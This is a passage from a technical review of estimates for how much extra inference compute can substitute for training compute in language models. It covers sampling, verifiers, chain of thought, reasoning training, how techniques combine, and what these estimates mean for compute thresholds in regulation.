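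If a program can check answers with little compute and wrong attempts do no harm, the tradeoff grows to span 3 orders of magnitude of training compute and 6 of inference compute. For GPT-3, generating a million 1,000-token answers to one problem takes about 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so about 900 such problems would use as much compute as training the model did. Villalobos and Atkinson had in mind formal proofs and code that only has to pass automatic tests. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

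They also predicted that this span grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude on both axes for every tenfold increase in training compute. That is a steep extrapolation, and it requires a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues found that with ordinary unit tests, accuracy has a ceiling that more samples can't raise.

There are no figures for chain of thought. In 2023 a model either wrote out its steps or didn't, so researchers couldn't plot the tradeoff between training and inference compute as a curve. Reasoning models with several effort settings have since removed that obstacle.

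In the table, most techniques can replace between 1 and 1.6 orders of magnitude of training compute, and sampling can replace 3 when answers are easy to check. Dividing each technique's inference span by its training span gives an average exchange rate of about 0.6 for overtraining, 1 for pruning and tree search, 1.45 for sampling when answers are hard to check and 2 when they are easy to check. Villalobos and Atkinson declined to give a precise general figure, but their rule of thumb is that each technique saves around one order of magnitude of either kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of the other.

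### Where models sit on the curves

A span is useful only if a model hasn't already used it up. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore noted in the table how developers used each technique in 2023. Typical models had no overtraining or pruning, so developers could still cut inference compute by training more. Most answered without sampling or chains of thought, so users could still improve them by using more inference compute. Epoch AI reprinted the table in its article on allocating compute.

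In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the ratio of parameter count to the compute-optimal number falls by 42% a year, halving about every 15 months. By the simplified loss formula, Llama 3 8B is already 4.3 times (0.63 orders of magnitude) smaller than a compute-optimal model with the same loss, which is nearly the whole inference span for overtraining. A developer starting from such a model can save a lot of training compute by switching to a larger one, but can save little more inference compute by overtraining. Reasoning models likewise write long chains of thought by default, so a user who asks one to think harder starts partway along the curve.

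### Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gains

Davidson and colleagues looked more broadly at anything that improves a model after pre-training, whether or not it uses more inference compute. Their five categories are tools (such as a web browser), prompting, scaffolding, choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Scaffolding means programs that organise a model's work and pass information between copies of it.

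They took their data from one paper per technique. Most of their estimates are lower bounds from pairs of models, and when a benchmark had several pairs, they normally used the one with the largest ratio of training compute. When they found no suitable pair, they sometimes fitted a line relating the score to the logarithm of training compute. In one case, a verifier trained on human judgements of every step, rather than only on final answers, raised a maths score by 8 points, while about 200 times the pre-training compute had raised it by 20. The verifier's gain is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

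Most of the gains were equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 5, and some by a factor of more than 20. Epoch AI summarises the typical range in this work as 5 to 30 times. Fine-tuning a model to use a technique usually took less than 1 per cent of its pre-training compute.

These gains are not rates of exchange between inference and training compute, because eight of the 16 rows in the results add at most 10 per cent to inference compute. The largest gain, more than 3,900, belongs to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and it needs no extra inference compute. That gain is based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what the training optimised. InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

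The techniques that do use more inference compute can be converted as in the worked example, by accounting for the fact that the smaller model uses less compute per token. For AlphaCode, this adjustment halves the rate. A version with about 300 million parameters and a million samples per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter version with 1,000 samples, and the larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train. Measured in samples, that is 3 orders of magnitude more inference in exchange for 2 orders of magnitude less training compute, a rate of 1.5. But the smaller model uses about 31 times less compute per token, so inference compute rises only about 33-fold and the rate is about 0.75.

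LATS is a scaffolding program that has a model write, test and revise code along several branches. With it, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on HumanEval's programming tasks, using about 80 times its normal inference compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, although OpenAI has published neither figure. If both models were compute-optimal, GPT-3.5 with LATS would use about 25 times the inference compute of GPT-4 answering directly, a rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute per order of magnitude of training compute.

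### How much the gain depends on the task

A technique's gains can vary widely between tasks. Google's Minerva is a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific and mathematical text. Davidson and colleagues estimated Minerva's gains on four benchmarks, with and without majority voting, by fitting lines to PaLM's scores. Dividing the gain with voting by the gain without it isolates the contribution of voting.

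| Benchmark | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain with majority voting added | Contribution of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| MMLU, science and maths subjects | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | 700 |

The estimated gain from voting is hundreds of times larger on MATH than on GSM8K because ordinary PaLM improved so slowly with scale on MATH that any real improvement equals a very large increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues call some of these numbers implausible and warn that a high gain may only mean that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark.

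The headline gain of about 9 for chain of thought comes from PaLM, whose largest version had too little training text for its size. Repeating the estimate with a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic gave a gain between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight question sets. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless result.

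If the written steps make answers ten times longer, the PaLM result has an exchange rate of about 0.1, while the rates for the seven question sets range from about 2 to 12. Most of those sets test knowledge and everyday reasoning rather than calculation. A single rate for chain of thought would therefore be misleading, even for models of the same period.

Davidson and colleagues' data choices bias the estimates in both directions. Using lower bounds understates the gains, while keeping the best pair and relying on papers whose authors chose benchmarks that suited their technique overstate them. The definition is also ambiguous when a technique helps large models more than small ones, because the compute a plain model would need to catch up then differs from the compute a developer could save by training a smaller model with the technique.

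### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Ruiloba Portilla looked for the trade-off in published results for recent models, most of them reasoning models. The method groups the results by training compute and tokens per answer, then averages the ten best in each group. On GPQA Diamond, replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.16 orders of magnitude more tokens, as calculated earlier. On a test of reasoning over long documents, it takes about one order of magnitude more tokens.

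These groups contain different models rather than versions of one model. As with Epoch AI's curves for reasoning models, the models with more training compute are often also newer and better trained, so making up for less training compute may take fewer tokens than estimated. Ruiloba Portilla describes the result as in line with Villalobos and Atkinson, but their range of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude is wide enough that a result could easily fall within it.

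OpenAI's two gpt-oss models give a cleaner comparison because they came out on the same day. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service conversations. The number of tokens needed to replace a given amount of training therefore depends on the task and the starting point.

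*Scale or Reason* (2025) reports an experiment designed for this kind of comparison. The researchers fine-tuned models of several sizes either on ordinary answers or on reasoning written by a stronger model. On general multiple-choice tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary fine-tuning matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model with a fifth of the training compute. By the 6ND formula, the smaller model must have trained on about 12 times as many tokens. That is plausible for fine-tuning, since reasoning models wrote answers 7 to 15 times longer, but the fivefold difference can't include pre-training, which takes much more compute.

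If both models had the same amount of pre-training text, the larger ordinary model took 2.3 times the pre-training compute of the small reasoning model. The reasoning model's answers are 10 to 15 times longer, so it uses 4 to 6 times the inference compute, which gives an exchange rate of roughly 2. Reasoning did better on open-ended questions, where answers were only about 7 times longer and some reasoning models were as efficient as any ordinary model. But for a developer with a fixed fine-tuning budget, a larger ordinary model was better at every scale tested.

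Two other works model training and inference together instead of comparing separate estimates. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* fits one law to model size, amount of training text and number of samples, so a developer can choose all three for a total budget. It measures success by coverage, so it assumes someone can pick out the correct sample. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) is more abstract and treats reasoning as a directed random search through the skills a model learned in training.

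In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) offer round figures for lawmakers. They write that increasing inference compute by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude usually saves about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, and that for maths and coding, an increase of 5 to 6 orders saves 3 to 4. They ran no new experiments, and they note that the underlying studies weren't designed to measure such savings.

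### The estimates side by side

All quantities in the table are in orders of magnitude. The rows from Davidson and colleagues, *Scale or Reason*, and Epoch AI's Ho and Berg, who compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, account for the smaller model using less compute per token. "Measured" means that two models with known scores were compared directly. "Fitted" means that the estimate depends on a fitted curve. "Judged" means that someone chose a round figure or had to guess an important quantity.

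| Source | Technique | Task | Training compute saved | Inference compute spent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Undoing overtraining | Predicting text | 1.2 | 0.7 | Fitted |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Tree search | Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | Fitted |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Undoing pruning | General | about 1 | about 1 | Fitted |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Sampling, expensive check | Competition programming | 1 | 1.45 | Fitted |
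| Villalobos and Atkinson | Sampling, cheap check | Code with tests, formal proofs | 3 | 6 | Fitted, then extended by judgement |
| Davidson and colleagues | 1,000 times the samples | Competition programming | over 2 | 1.5 | Measured |
| Davidson and colleagues | Verifier with 100 solutions | GSM8K | over 1.4 | 0.9 | Measured |
| Davidson and colleagues | LATS | HumanEval | over 1 | 1.4 | Judged |
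| Davidson and colleagues | Chain of thought, PaLM | GSM8K | 0.9 | 0.1 | Measured, answer length judged |
| Davidson and colleagues | Chain of thought, Anthropic model | Seven question sets | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 | Fitted, answer length judged |
| Ho and Berg | Reasoning training and longer answers | Maths and science | about 1 | 0.8 to 1.3 | Fitted |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Longer reasoning | GPQA Diamond | 1 | 1.2 (tokens) | Measured, on averages of unlike models |
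| *Scale or Reason* | Training on written reasoning | Multiple choice | 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Measured, pre-training judged |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Inference in general | General | about 2 | 2 to 3 | Judged |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Inference in general | Maths and coding | 3 to 4 | 5 to 6 | Judged |

Only Villalobos and Atkinson's fitted figures cover the whole range over which a technique can replace training compute. Most of the others compare two points on a curve, so they show that a technique can save at least that much, but not the most it can save. The saving of 1.4 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues give for a verifier reflects the gap between available GPT-3 model sizes, not a limit of verification.

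The savings cluster around one order of magnitude partly because researchers usually compare neighbouring sizes in a family of models, which tend to differ by a factor of 2 to 30 in training compute. The inference column is more informative. Saving about one order of magnitude of training compute takes anywhere from almost no extra inference compute, for chain of thought on arithmetic, to about one and a half orders of magnitude more.

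### Estimates that share data

Several rows in the table are not independent evidence. Villalobos and Atkinson's figure for sampling with expensive checks and Davidson and colleagues' figure for 1,000 times the samples both come from AlphaCode. The rates are almost identical when counted in samples (1.45 and 1.5), but this shows only that the two groups read the same results similarly.

Ord's exchange rate of 1 to 2 is based on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson. Villalobos and Atkinson took their tree-search figures from Jones, so that evidence is counted twice. Their overtraining row also relies on the same experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues as most calculations that use the loss formula.

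The authors also overlap, since Pablo Villalobos co-wrote the Epoch AI table, the paper by Davidson and colleagues, and the paper on legal loopholes. The higher savings in the paper on loopholes are close to what Villalobos and Atkinson had expected from combining techniques, so they aren't a separate finding.

Later publications have also changed the estimates when repeating them. Villalobos and Atkinson wrote of saving around one order of magnitude of training compute by using "somewhat more than" one order more inference compute. For simplicity, Epoch AI's article on allocating compute assumed an even exchange. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* put the saving at 1 to 2 orders of training compute for 1 to 3 of inference compute. It also gave 1 to 2 orders for the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied, although a 5- to 30-fold gain is only 0.7 to 1.5 orders. Each change is small,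 but together they turn a saving of about one order into one of about two.

Ruiloba Portilla and *Scale or Reason* report newer results from separate data. Their rates for reasoning models, roughly 1 and 2, support the general size of the earlier estimates. Neither tested repeated sampling with a check that takes little compute, the only technique in the table with a span of three orders of magnitude.

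### Use in forecasts

Epoch AI used the trade-off to explain why a year of OpenAI's inference and the training of a large model took similar amounts of compute. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A large model at that time was trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. Splitting compute about equally between training and inference minimizes the total if increasing one by some factor allows the other to be cut by roughly the same factor.

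*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites company figures that also point to rough parity. Inference took 60 per cent of the energy Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Meta reported 65 per cent for its language model in 2022. Energy isn't the same as compute, and Google's total covers much more than language models. Epoch AI adds that the argument fails if developers have exhausted the known ways of saving inference compute. That may already be close to happening for heavily overtrained small models.

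Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* bases an economic argument on the same trade-off. A company can double its output by running twice as many copies of a model, or by doubling training compute to make each copy more efficient. Doing both would quadruple output for twice the total compute, giving increasing returns to scale, which most industries don't have. But the argument depends on an exchange rate close to 1 and holds only within the span of the trade-off.

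*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the estimates to argue for diminishing returns. In its version of Villalobos and Atkinson's model, doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged, so exponential growth in inference would run into the same diminishing returns as growth in training. That version leaves out the limits on the span. Including them would strengthen the conclusion, because inference compute would stop helping sooner. The paper acknowledges that large amounts of inference might be different in kind, for example if they made new sorts of training possible.

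### Use in arguments about thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to build a capable model while staying under a legal limit on training compute. They estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the training compute needed by up to a factor of 10, and that enlarging one can save 20 to 76 per cent. They would count fine-tuning toward the limit once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. Extra inference is by far the largest loophole, with savings of a factor of about 100, and they recommend that the United States and the European Union take it into account.

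Applied literally, their general figure means that any model trained with more than 10²³ operations could perform like one at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. For maths and coding, the limit would fall to between 10²¹ and 10²². A compute-optimal model at 10²¹ has about 3 billion parameters. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, assuming the usual 300 billion tokens. It solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 tries. A saving of three or four orders of magnitude therefore can't apply to every model and task, and a regulator who assumed that it did would regulate many harmless models.

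A rule that counts inference compute would also be hard to apply, because inference compute depends on each user, while training compute is fixed when a developer releases a model. The rule would have to assume some maximum, and the sensible maximum depends on the task and on how well users can check the answers.

Ruiloba Portilla tested a stricter proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt superintelligence development until it can be done safely. MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². A saving of one order of magnitude would let a model trained at the 10²⁴ limit perform like one trained with 10²⁵ operations. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain useful but should allow for such a jump.

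A model that uses a lot of inference compute can also write training data for its successor. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that the policy consequences depend on whether developers use the extra inference compute to generate such data or to answer users. Ruiloba Portilla finds this harder to dismiss because generating the data is rapidly getting cheaper. The median estimate is that the cost of running a fixed set of benchmarks falls by a factor of 73 each year, but other ways of averaging the same data give factors of 27 and 32,000.

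Compute spent on reasoning training and compute spent on pre-training differ in value, which complicates reference curves and is also a problem for regulators. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* includes this among its objections to compute thresholds.

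## Whether the savings add up when techniques are combined

Two techniques that separately save one and two orders of magnitude of training compute do not necessarily save three together. If the savings did add up, the training spans in Villalobos and Atkinson's table would total about 4.8 orders of magnitude, using the row for sampling when answers are hard to check. A model using all four techniques would then perform like one with 63,000 times its training compute.

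The sum is right only if each technique helps just as much when the other is already in use. If techniques A and B have compute-equivalent gains of g_A and g_B, their joint gain is

log g_AB = log g_A + log g_B + i

where i is the interaction between them. The savings add up exactly when i is zero. Measuring i takes four scores: with neither technique, with each alone and with both.

When techniques are combined, their increases in inference compute usually multiply, even if their benefits overlap. If a model writes 100 answers instead of one, and each is 10 times as long, it uses 1,000 times as many tokens.

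### Sums that are too high or too low

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and each tenfold increase in training compute lets it solve 10 more. Technique A lets it solve 10 of the remaining problems, which saves one order of magnitude of training compute, and technique B lets it solve 20, which saves two. If A and B help with different problems, the model solves 90 with both, and the saving is three orders. If 8 of A's 10 problems are also among B's 20, the model solves only 82, and the saving is 2.2 orders, or a factor of about 160 instead of 1,000. If each technique alone uses one order of inference compute per order of training compute saved (an exchange rate of 1), the pair uses three orders of inference compute to save 2.2 orders of training compute, a rate of about 1.4.

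The shape of the reference curve also affects whether the savings add up. Suppose one technique raises a score from 60 to 70 per cent and another raises it from 60 to 80 per cent, and they help with different problems, so together they reach 90 per cent. On a standard S-curve, the combined gain is equivalent to 26 per cent more orders of magnitude of training compute than the two separate gains added together. The techniques would then seem to reinforce each other, although neither makes the other work better.

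Sampling and verification reinforce each other. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10 per cent of its tries. Drawing 20 answers and submitting one at random leaves accuracy at 10 per cent. Adding a perfect verifier to a single answer also leaves it at 10 per cent, because the verifier has no other answers to choose from. Drawing 20 answers and using the verifier to pick a correct one raises accuracy to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent.

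The gain from a better verifier also depends on the number of answers sampled. By Iyengar's formula, accuracy with 20 answers is 52 per cent if the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If it accepts only 1 per cent of wrong answers, accuracy rises to 83 per cent. The better verifier adds 31 points with 20 answers but none with a single answer.

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on real programs. Five inexpensive reasoning models each wrote three programs for each of 100 competition problems, and the researchers compared ways of choosing one program from each of the resulting 500 sets. With a single attempt, the models solved 419 of the 500 cases. When each model read its own three programs and picked one, the total fell to 376. Choosing the program that passed the most example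 tests from the problem statement solved 453, close to the maximum of 457, the number of sets that contained a correct program.

Adding the same extra samples reduced the number of solutions by 43 with one selection method and increased it by 34 with the other. Much of the loss occurred because models failed to return a choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases brings the total to 437, and better selection accounts for the remaining difference of 16 solutions.

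### What the authors of the estimates expect

The rule of thumb that Epoch AI quotes, a saving of around one order of magnitude, applies to a single technique. Villalobos and Atkinson found cases in which combining two techniques saved as much as the two separate savings added together, but they consider these cases special. They expect techniques that work through the same mechanism to interfere with each other. Overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of parameters, so they probably combine badly, while overtraining and tree search combine well. A third technique usually adds little, so Villalobos and Atkinson put the limit for combinations at two to three orders of magnitude, or more where checking an answer takes little compute, though this is their judgement, not a measurement.

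Davidson and colleagues also suspect diminishing returns, because multiplying just a few of their estimated gains gives an implausibly large number. They had too little data to test this, since few studies report results for techniques both separately and together. Their figures for Minerva don't include majority voting without fine-tuning, so we can't use them to work out how the two techniques interact.

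AlphaCode's developers made six changes, one after another, to a 1-billion-parameter version of the model. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent overall, but three of the six changes lowered it.

The largest of these gains, a factor of 3,900 for InstructGPT, comes from multiplying two factors. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations improved results more than making the model 30 times larger, and reinforcement learning then improved them more than making it 130 times larger. OpenAI measured the effect of reinforcement learning on models that had already been fine-tuned, so the two factors don't count the same improvement twice. But multiplying them assumes that fine-tuning would be worth as much for a model 130 times larger.

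### Overtraining with sampling

Overtraining complements sampling because a smaller model can draw more answers for the same inference compute. A model one-third the size of a compute-optimal one needs about twice the training compute to reach the same loss, but it can draw three times as many answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the share of unsolved problems varied roughly inversely with the square root of the number of tries. If that relationship holds here and sampling helps both models equally, the smaller model leaves 42 per cent fewer problems unsolved.

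*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* adds a term for sampling to the loss formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here k is the number of answers drawn, and L is the average negative logarithm of coverage, the chance that at least one answer is correct. For a model of size N with an inference budget of C operations per token position, k equals C/(2N), so halving the model's size doubles the number of answers. Another version of the law predicts coverage from the ordinary loss, using a spread of easy and hard questions.

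Both versions assume that sampling helps two models equally if they have the same loss, even if one is overtrained, so they set this interaction to zero. The researchers fitted the laws to 85 existing models, then predicted the results of 21 overtrained models they had trained themselves. The formula above was off by 2.8 per cent and the alternative by 8.4 per cent, and both were somewhat too optimistic. The assumption seems to hold approximately, though part of the error could come from the loss formula rather than from sampling.

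They then compared models with equal budgets, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations for training and 2 × 10⁹ for inference. The best overtrained model had higher coverage on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the inference budget allowed 27 answers from a 37-million-parameter model, which scored 49.9 per cent, and about two from a 455-million-parameter model, which scored 27.3 per cent. The smaller model had about 3,100 training tokens per parameter, by the 6ND formula.

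The other comparisons are less convincing. On five tasks, the comparison model had 901 million parameters, so the training budget allowed about 5 tokens per parameter instead of the usual 20, and the model could generate only one answer. On three tasks, even the better model scored below 2 per cent. Fine-tuning raised the scores but could narrow the gap between the models. On SciQ, a set of science questions, an overtrained model scored 66.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, while the comparison model scored 57.6 per cent.

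### Reasoning training with sampling

Reinforcement learning makes a model's single answer more likely to be right. If it does this mainly by raising the chance of solutions the model could already find by luck, it helps with the same problems as repeated sampling, and the savings overlap.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported that the overlap was nearly complete. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using maths, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained versions did better with one try, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. In one of their training runs, single-try accuracy on the training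 problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while coverage with 256 tries fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' coverage. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it could solve, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems.

In these results, the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training is above 1 for a single try, falls to 1 where the trained and base models' coverage curves cross, and is below 1 after that. With enough tries, combining reasoning training with repeated sampling is worse than repeated sampling from the base model. This applies only to coverage, so the trained model may still be better for a user with no verifier. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger model's written reasoning had higher coverage than its base model throughout.

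Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questioned the statistics behind such crossings. Estimates of coverage at 50 and 51 tries reuse the same answers, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. With a test designed for this, only one of nine published models showed a crossing at the usual token limits, and it no longer did after a correction for running several tests. Three of the four models that Yue and colleagues had relied on showed no crossing on this test even without the correction.

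The token limit can also create or hide a crossing, because base models tend to write longer answers and a tight limit cuts off more of their answers. DeepScaleR, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, showed no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens but a statistically supported one with 32,000.

Some trained models, however, do fall behind their base models when both are given many tries. On 1,060 competition problems with the 32,000-token limit, DeepScaleR was 7.6 points ahead of its base model with one try and 2.0 points behind with 128. Another model of the same size showed a similar reversal, but two 7-billion-parameter models did not. In a separate experiment with up to 4,096 tries, four reinforcement-learning-trained versions of a small model fell behind their base at around 200 tries and stayed behind. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

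Chen Yang also traced the losses to the 2 to 3 per cent of problems that the base model could solve but for which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. Hard problems still became easier on average after training. In one pair of AIME problems, the base model solved each in 14 of 128 tries. After training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a condition that could reconcile the conflicting results. The curves cross if and only if training lowers the success rate on the hardest problems and the test set contains enough of them.

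Training and sampling can also reinforce each other. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that use tools. On one category of tasks, the base model scored 36.3 per cent with one try and the trained model scored 33.5 per cent, but with 64 tries the trained model was 4 points ahead.

The interaction affects how a developer should divide training compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of the two. With a single try, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5 to 32 per cent for a model with 20 million parameters. With 16 tries, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models, and more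 pre-training was often a better use of the same compute. A developer who plans to sample many answers should therefore probably devote less training compute to reinforcement learning.

### Longer reasoning or more attempts

Longer reasoning and parallel attempts compete for the same inference compute, and comparisons at equal budgets disagree about which is better.

In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave five open models 3, 6 or 9 attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each on AIME and GPQA Diamond. The models either made independent attempts and took a majority vote, or used each new attempt to revise the earlier ones. Revision scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7 per cent with six rounds of revision and 30.0 per cent with six independent attempts.

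However, 4,096 tokens is short for a competition problem. An independent attempt that runs out of tokens may produce no answer to count in the vote, while a revision can build on the unfinished work. That might explain why voting with Qwen3-235B on AIME 2024 did no better with nine attempts (40.0 per cent) than with three (43.3 per cent).

Parallel attempts look better when each attempt has more tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with 16,000 tokens, reasoning models were about 22 per cent more accurate when they made parallel attempts than when they were repeatedly told to think more in a single attempt. *ParaThinker* (2025) found that the accuracy of a single chain levelled off as its token limit rose, and that a majority vote did better with the same total number of tokens. A vote among 64 chains of up to 32,000 tokens each scored far higher than any single chain.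 Voting can therefore still help after longer reasoning has stopped helping, so the two savings at least partly add up.

The conflicting results make sense if every attempt needs a certain minimum length. In the mathematical model of *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, branching has an advantage as long as each branch has enough compute to complete every step of the task. Short attempts do badly on tasks with many dependent steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this with Gemma 3 on long sequences of simple operations. Gemma 3 answered without a chain of thought, enough times to use as many tokens as a chain of thought would. Voting among these answers helped only slightly, much less than the chain of thought did.

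When attempts are already long, the choice between one long attempt and several shorter ones may matter little. In *Frontier-Eng* (2026), models improved engineering designs over a total of 256 steps. A single chain did best, but splitting the steps among four chains lowered the score by only 1 per cent, and splitting them among 16 lowered it by 9 per cent.

Revision can also undo good work. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of inexpensive models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 maths problems with one answer, 48 when it could criticise and revise that answer, and 52 when it chose among three answers. Both methods could use up to four times the tokens of a single answer, but in practice choosing among three cost nearly twice as much as revising. On 160 tasks in simulated apps, where a model can't take back its actions, the model's successes fell from 78 to 55 when it reviewed its work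 every two steps.

Most of these comparisons equalise the number of tokens rather than the number of operations. This favours long chains, because each token takes more compute in a longer text. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, for a model with an internal width of 4,096, one chain of 65,536 tokens takes about twice as much compute as 16 chains of 4,096 tokens each.

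## Testing the premises behind a common scale

Researchers get from separate experiments to a general exchange rate in several steps. When a small model using some technique scores the same as a larger model, they treat the two as equally able. If no larger model has a matching score, they use a reference curve to convert the gain into training compute. They then combine results from Hex, competition programming and school maths into a typical rate, and apply it to models much larger and newer than those in the experiments. Throughout, they assume that the published cases are typical.

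Some uses of the rate depend on less of this argument than others. Epoch AI's advice to spend similar amounts on training and inference requires only that the rate lies between about 0.1 and 10 near a developer's current position. The trade doesn't have to continue far in either direction. Ord's example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ requires the rate to hold across three orders of magnitude and on whatever tasks make the larger model dangerous.

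### Equal scores and equal ability

Two systems that each solve 70 of 100 problems may have only 40 of them in common. They may also score differently from each other on another benchmark. In the examples Davidson and colleagues collected, Toolformer outscored GPT-3 on facts, arithmetic and dates but showed no significant improvement in translation, even though its tools included a translator. Its compute-equivalent gain therefore ranges from 1 to more than 20. RETRO, a DeepMind method that lets a model look up similar passages while it predicts text, made a small model better than one 43 times its size on a set of Wikipedia articles. It made almost no difference on two of the other three sets of text.

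Some techniques have no equivalent in training compute. A model that can browse the web or run code can complete tasks that a model of any size can't attempt without those tools. For distillation, in which small models learn by imitating large ones, an equivalent based on benchmarks can overstate the gain, because these small models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Epoch AI describes heavily distilled models as more brittle overall.

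The best support for the premise comes from pre-training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have matching abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. Equal loss is therefore good evidence of equal ability when a developer compares an overtrained model with a compute-optimal one trained on the same text. Developers can't use loss to assess sampling, search or chain of thought, because these techniques don't change it.

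For those techniques, the defence is that many users have only one task. Someone who wants a proof in Lean doesn't care whether the system could also translate a letter, so equal scores are enough for that person. But equal scores don't show that a system is as capable in general as a model trained with ten times the compute, and arguments about legal thresholds depend on that general equivalence.

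### Errors in the reference curve

Suppose a technique raises a score from 50 to 60 per cent. If scores rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, the technique has a gain of 10. If they rise by only 5 points, the same improvement would take two tenfold increases, so the gain is 100. In general, a technique that adds Δ points has a gain of 10^(Δ/b), where b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds, so halving b squares the gain.

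The exchange rate also changes. The table applies the formula from the worked example to a technique that adds 10 points and uses 30 times the tokens, assuming compute-optimal models.

| Points per tenfold increase in training compute | Compute-equivalent gain | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| 2.5 | 10,000 | −0.13 |

In the last row, the small model needs less compute than the large one for both training and inference, so the rate is negative. Every row uses the same technique.

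One of Davidson and colleagues' estimates depends on such a slope. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, the search program LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier method. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 and used an estimated ten times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain from LATS at 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this very uncertain because the curve has only two points. The compute ratio is also a guess. If GPT-4 used 5 times as much compute, the gain would be 66, and if it used 20 times as much, the gain would be 2,400.

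The curve flattens near the top of a benchmark, which makes converting score gains into compute even less stable. On an S-curve that rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute at its midpoint, going from 50 to 60 per cent takes 10 times the compute. Going from 80 to 90 per cent takes about 110 times, and from 89 to 99 per cent about 1.8 million times. The result also depends on the assumed maximum score. If 5 per cent of the official answers are wrong and the highest realistic score is therefore 95 per cent, going from 80 to 90 per cent takes about 760 times the compute instead of 110. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, point out that when a method levels off below the target score, the gain is undefined, because no amount of compute would be enough.

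These examples assume that scores follow a regular curve, but many don't. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data relating pre-training loss to task scores. They found that a straight line fitted closely, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

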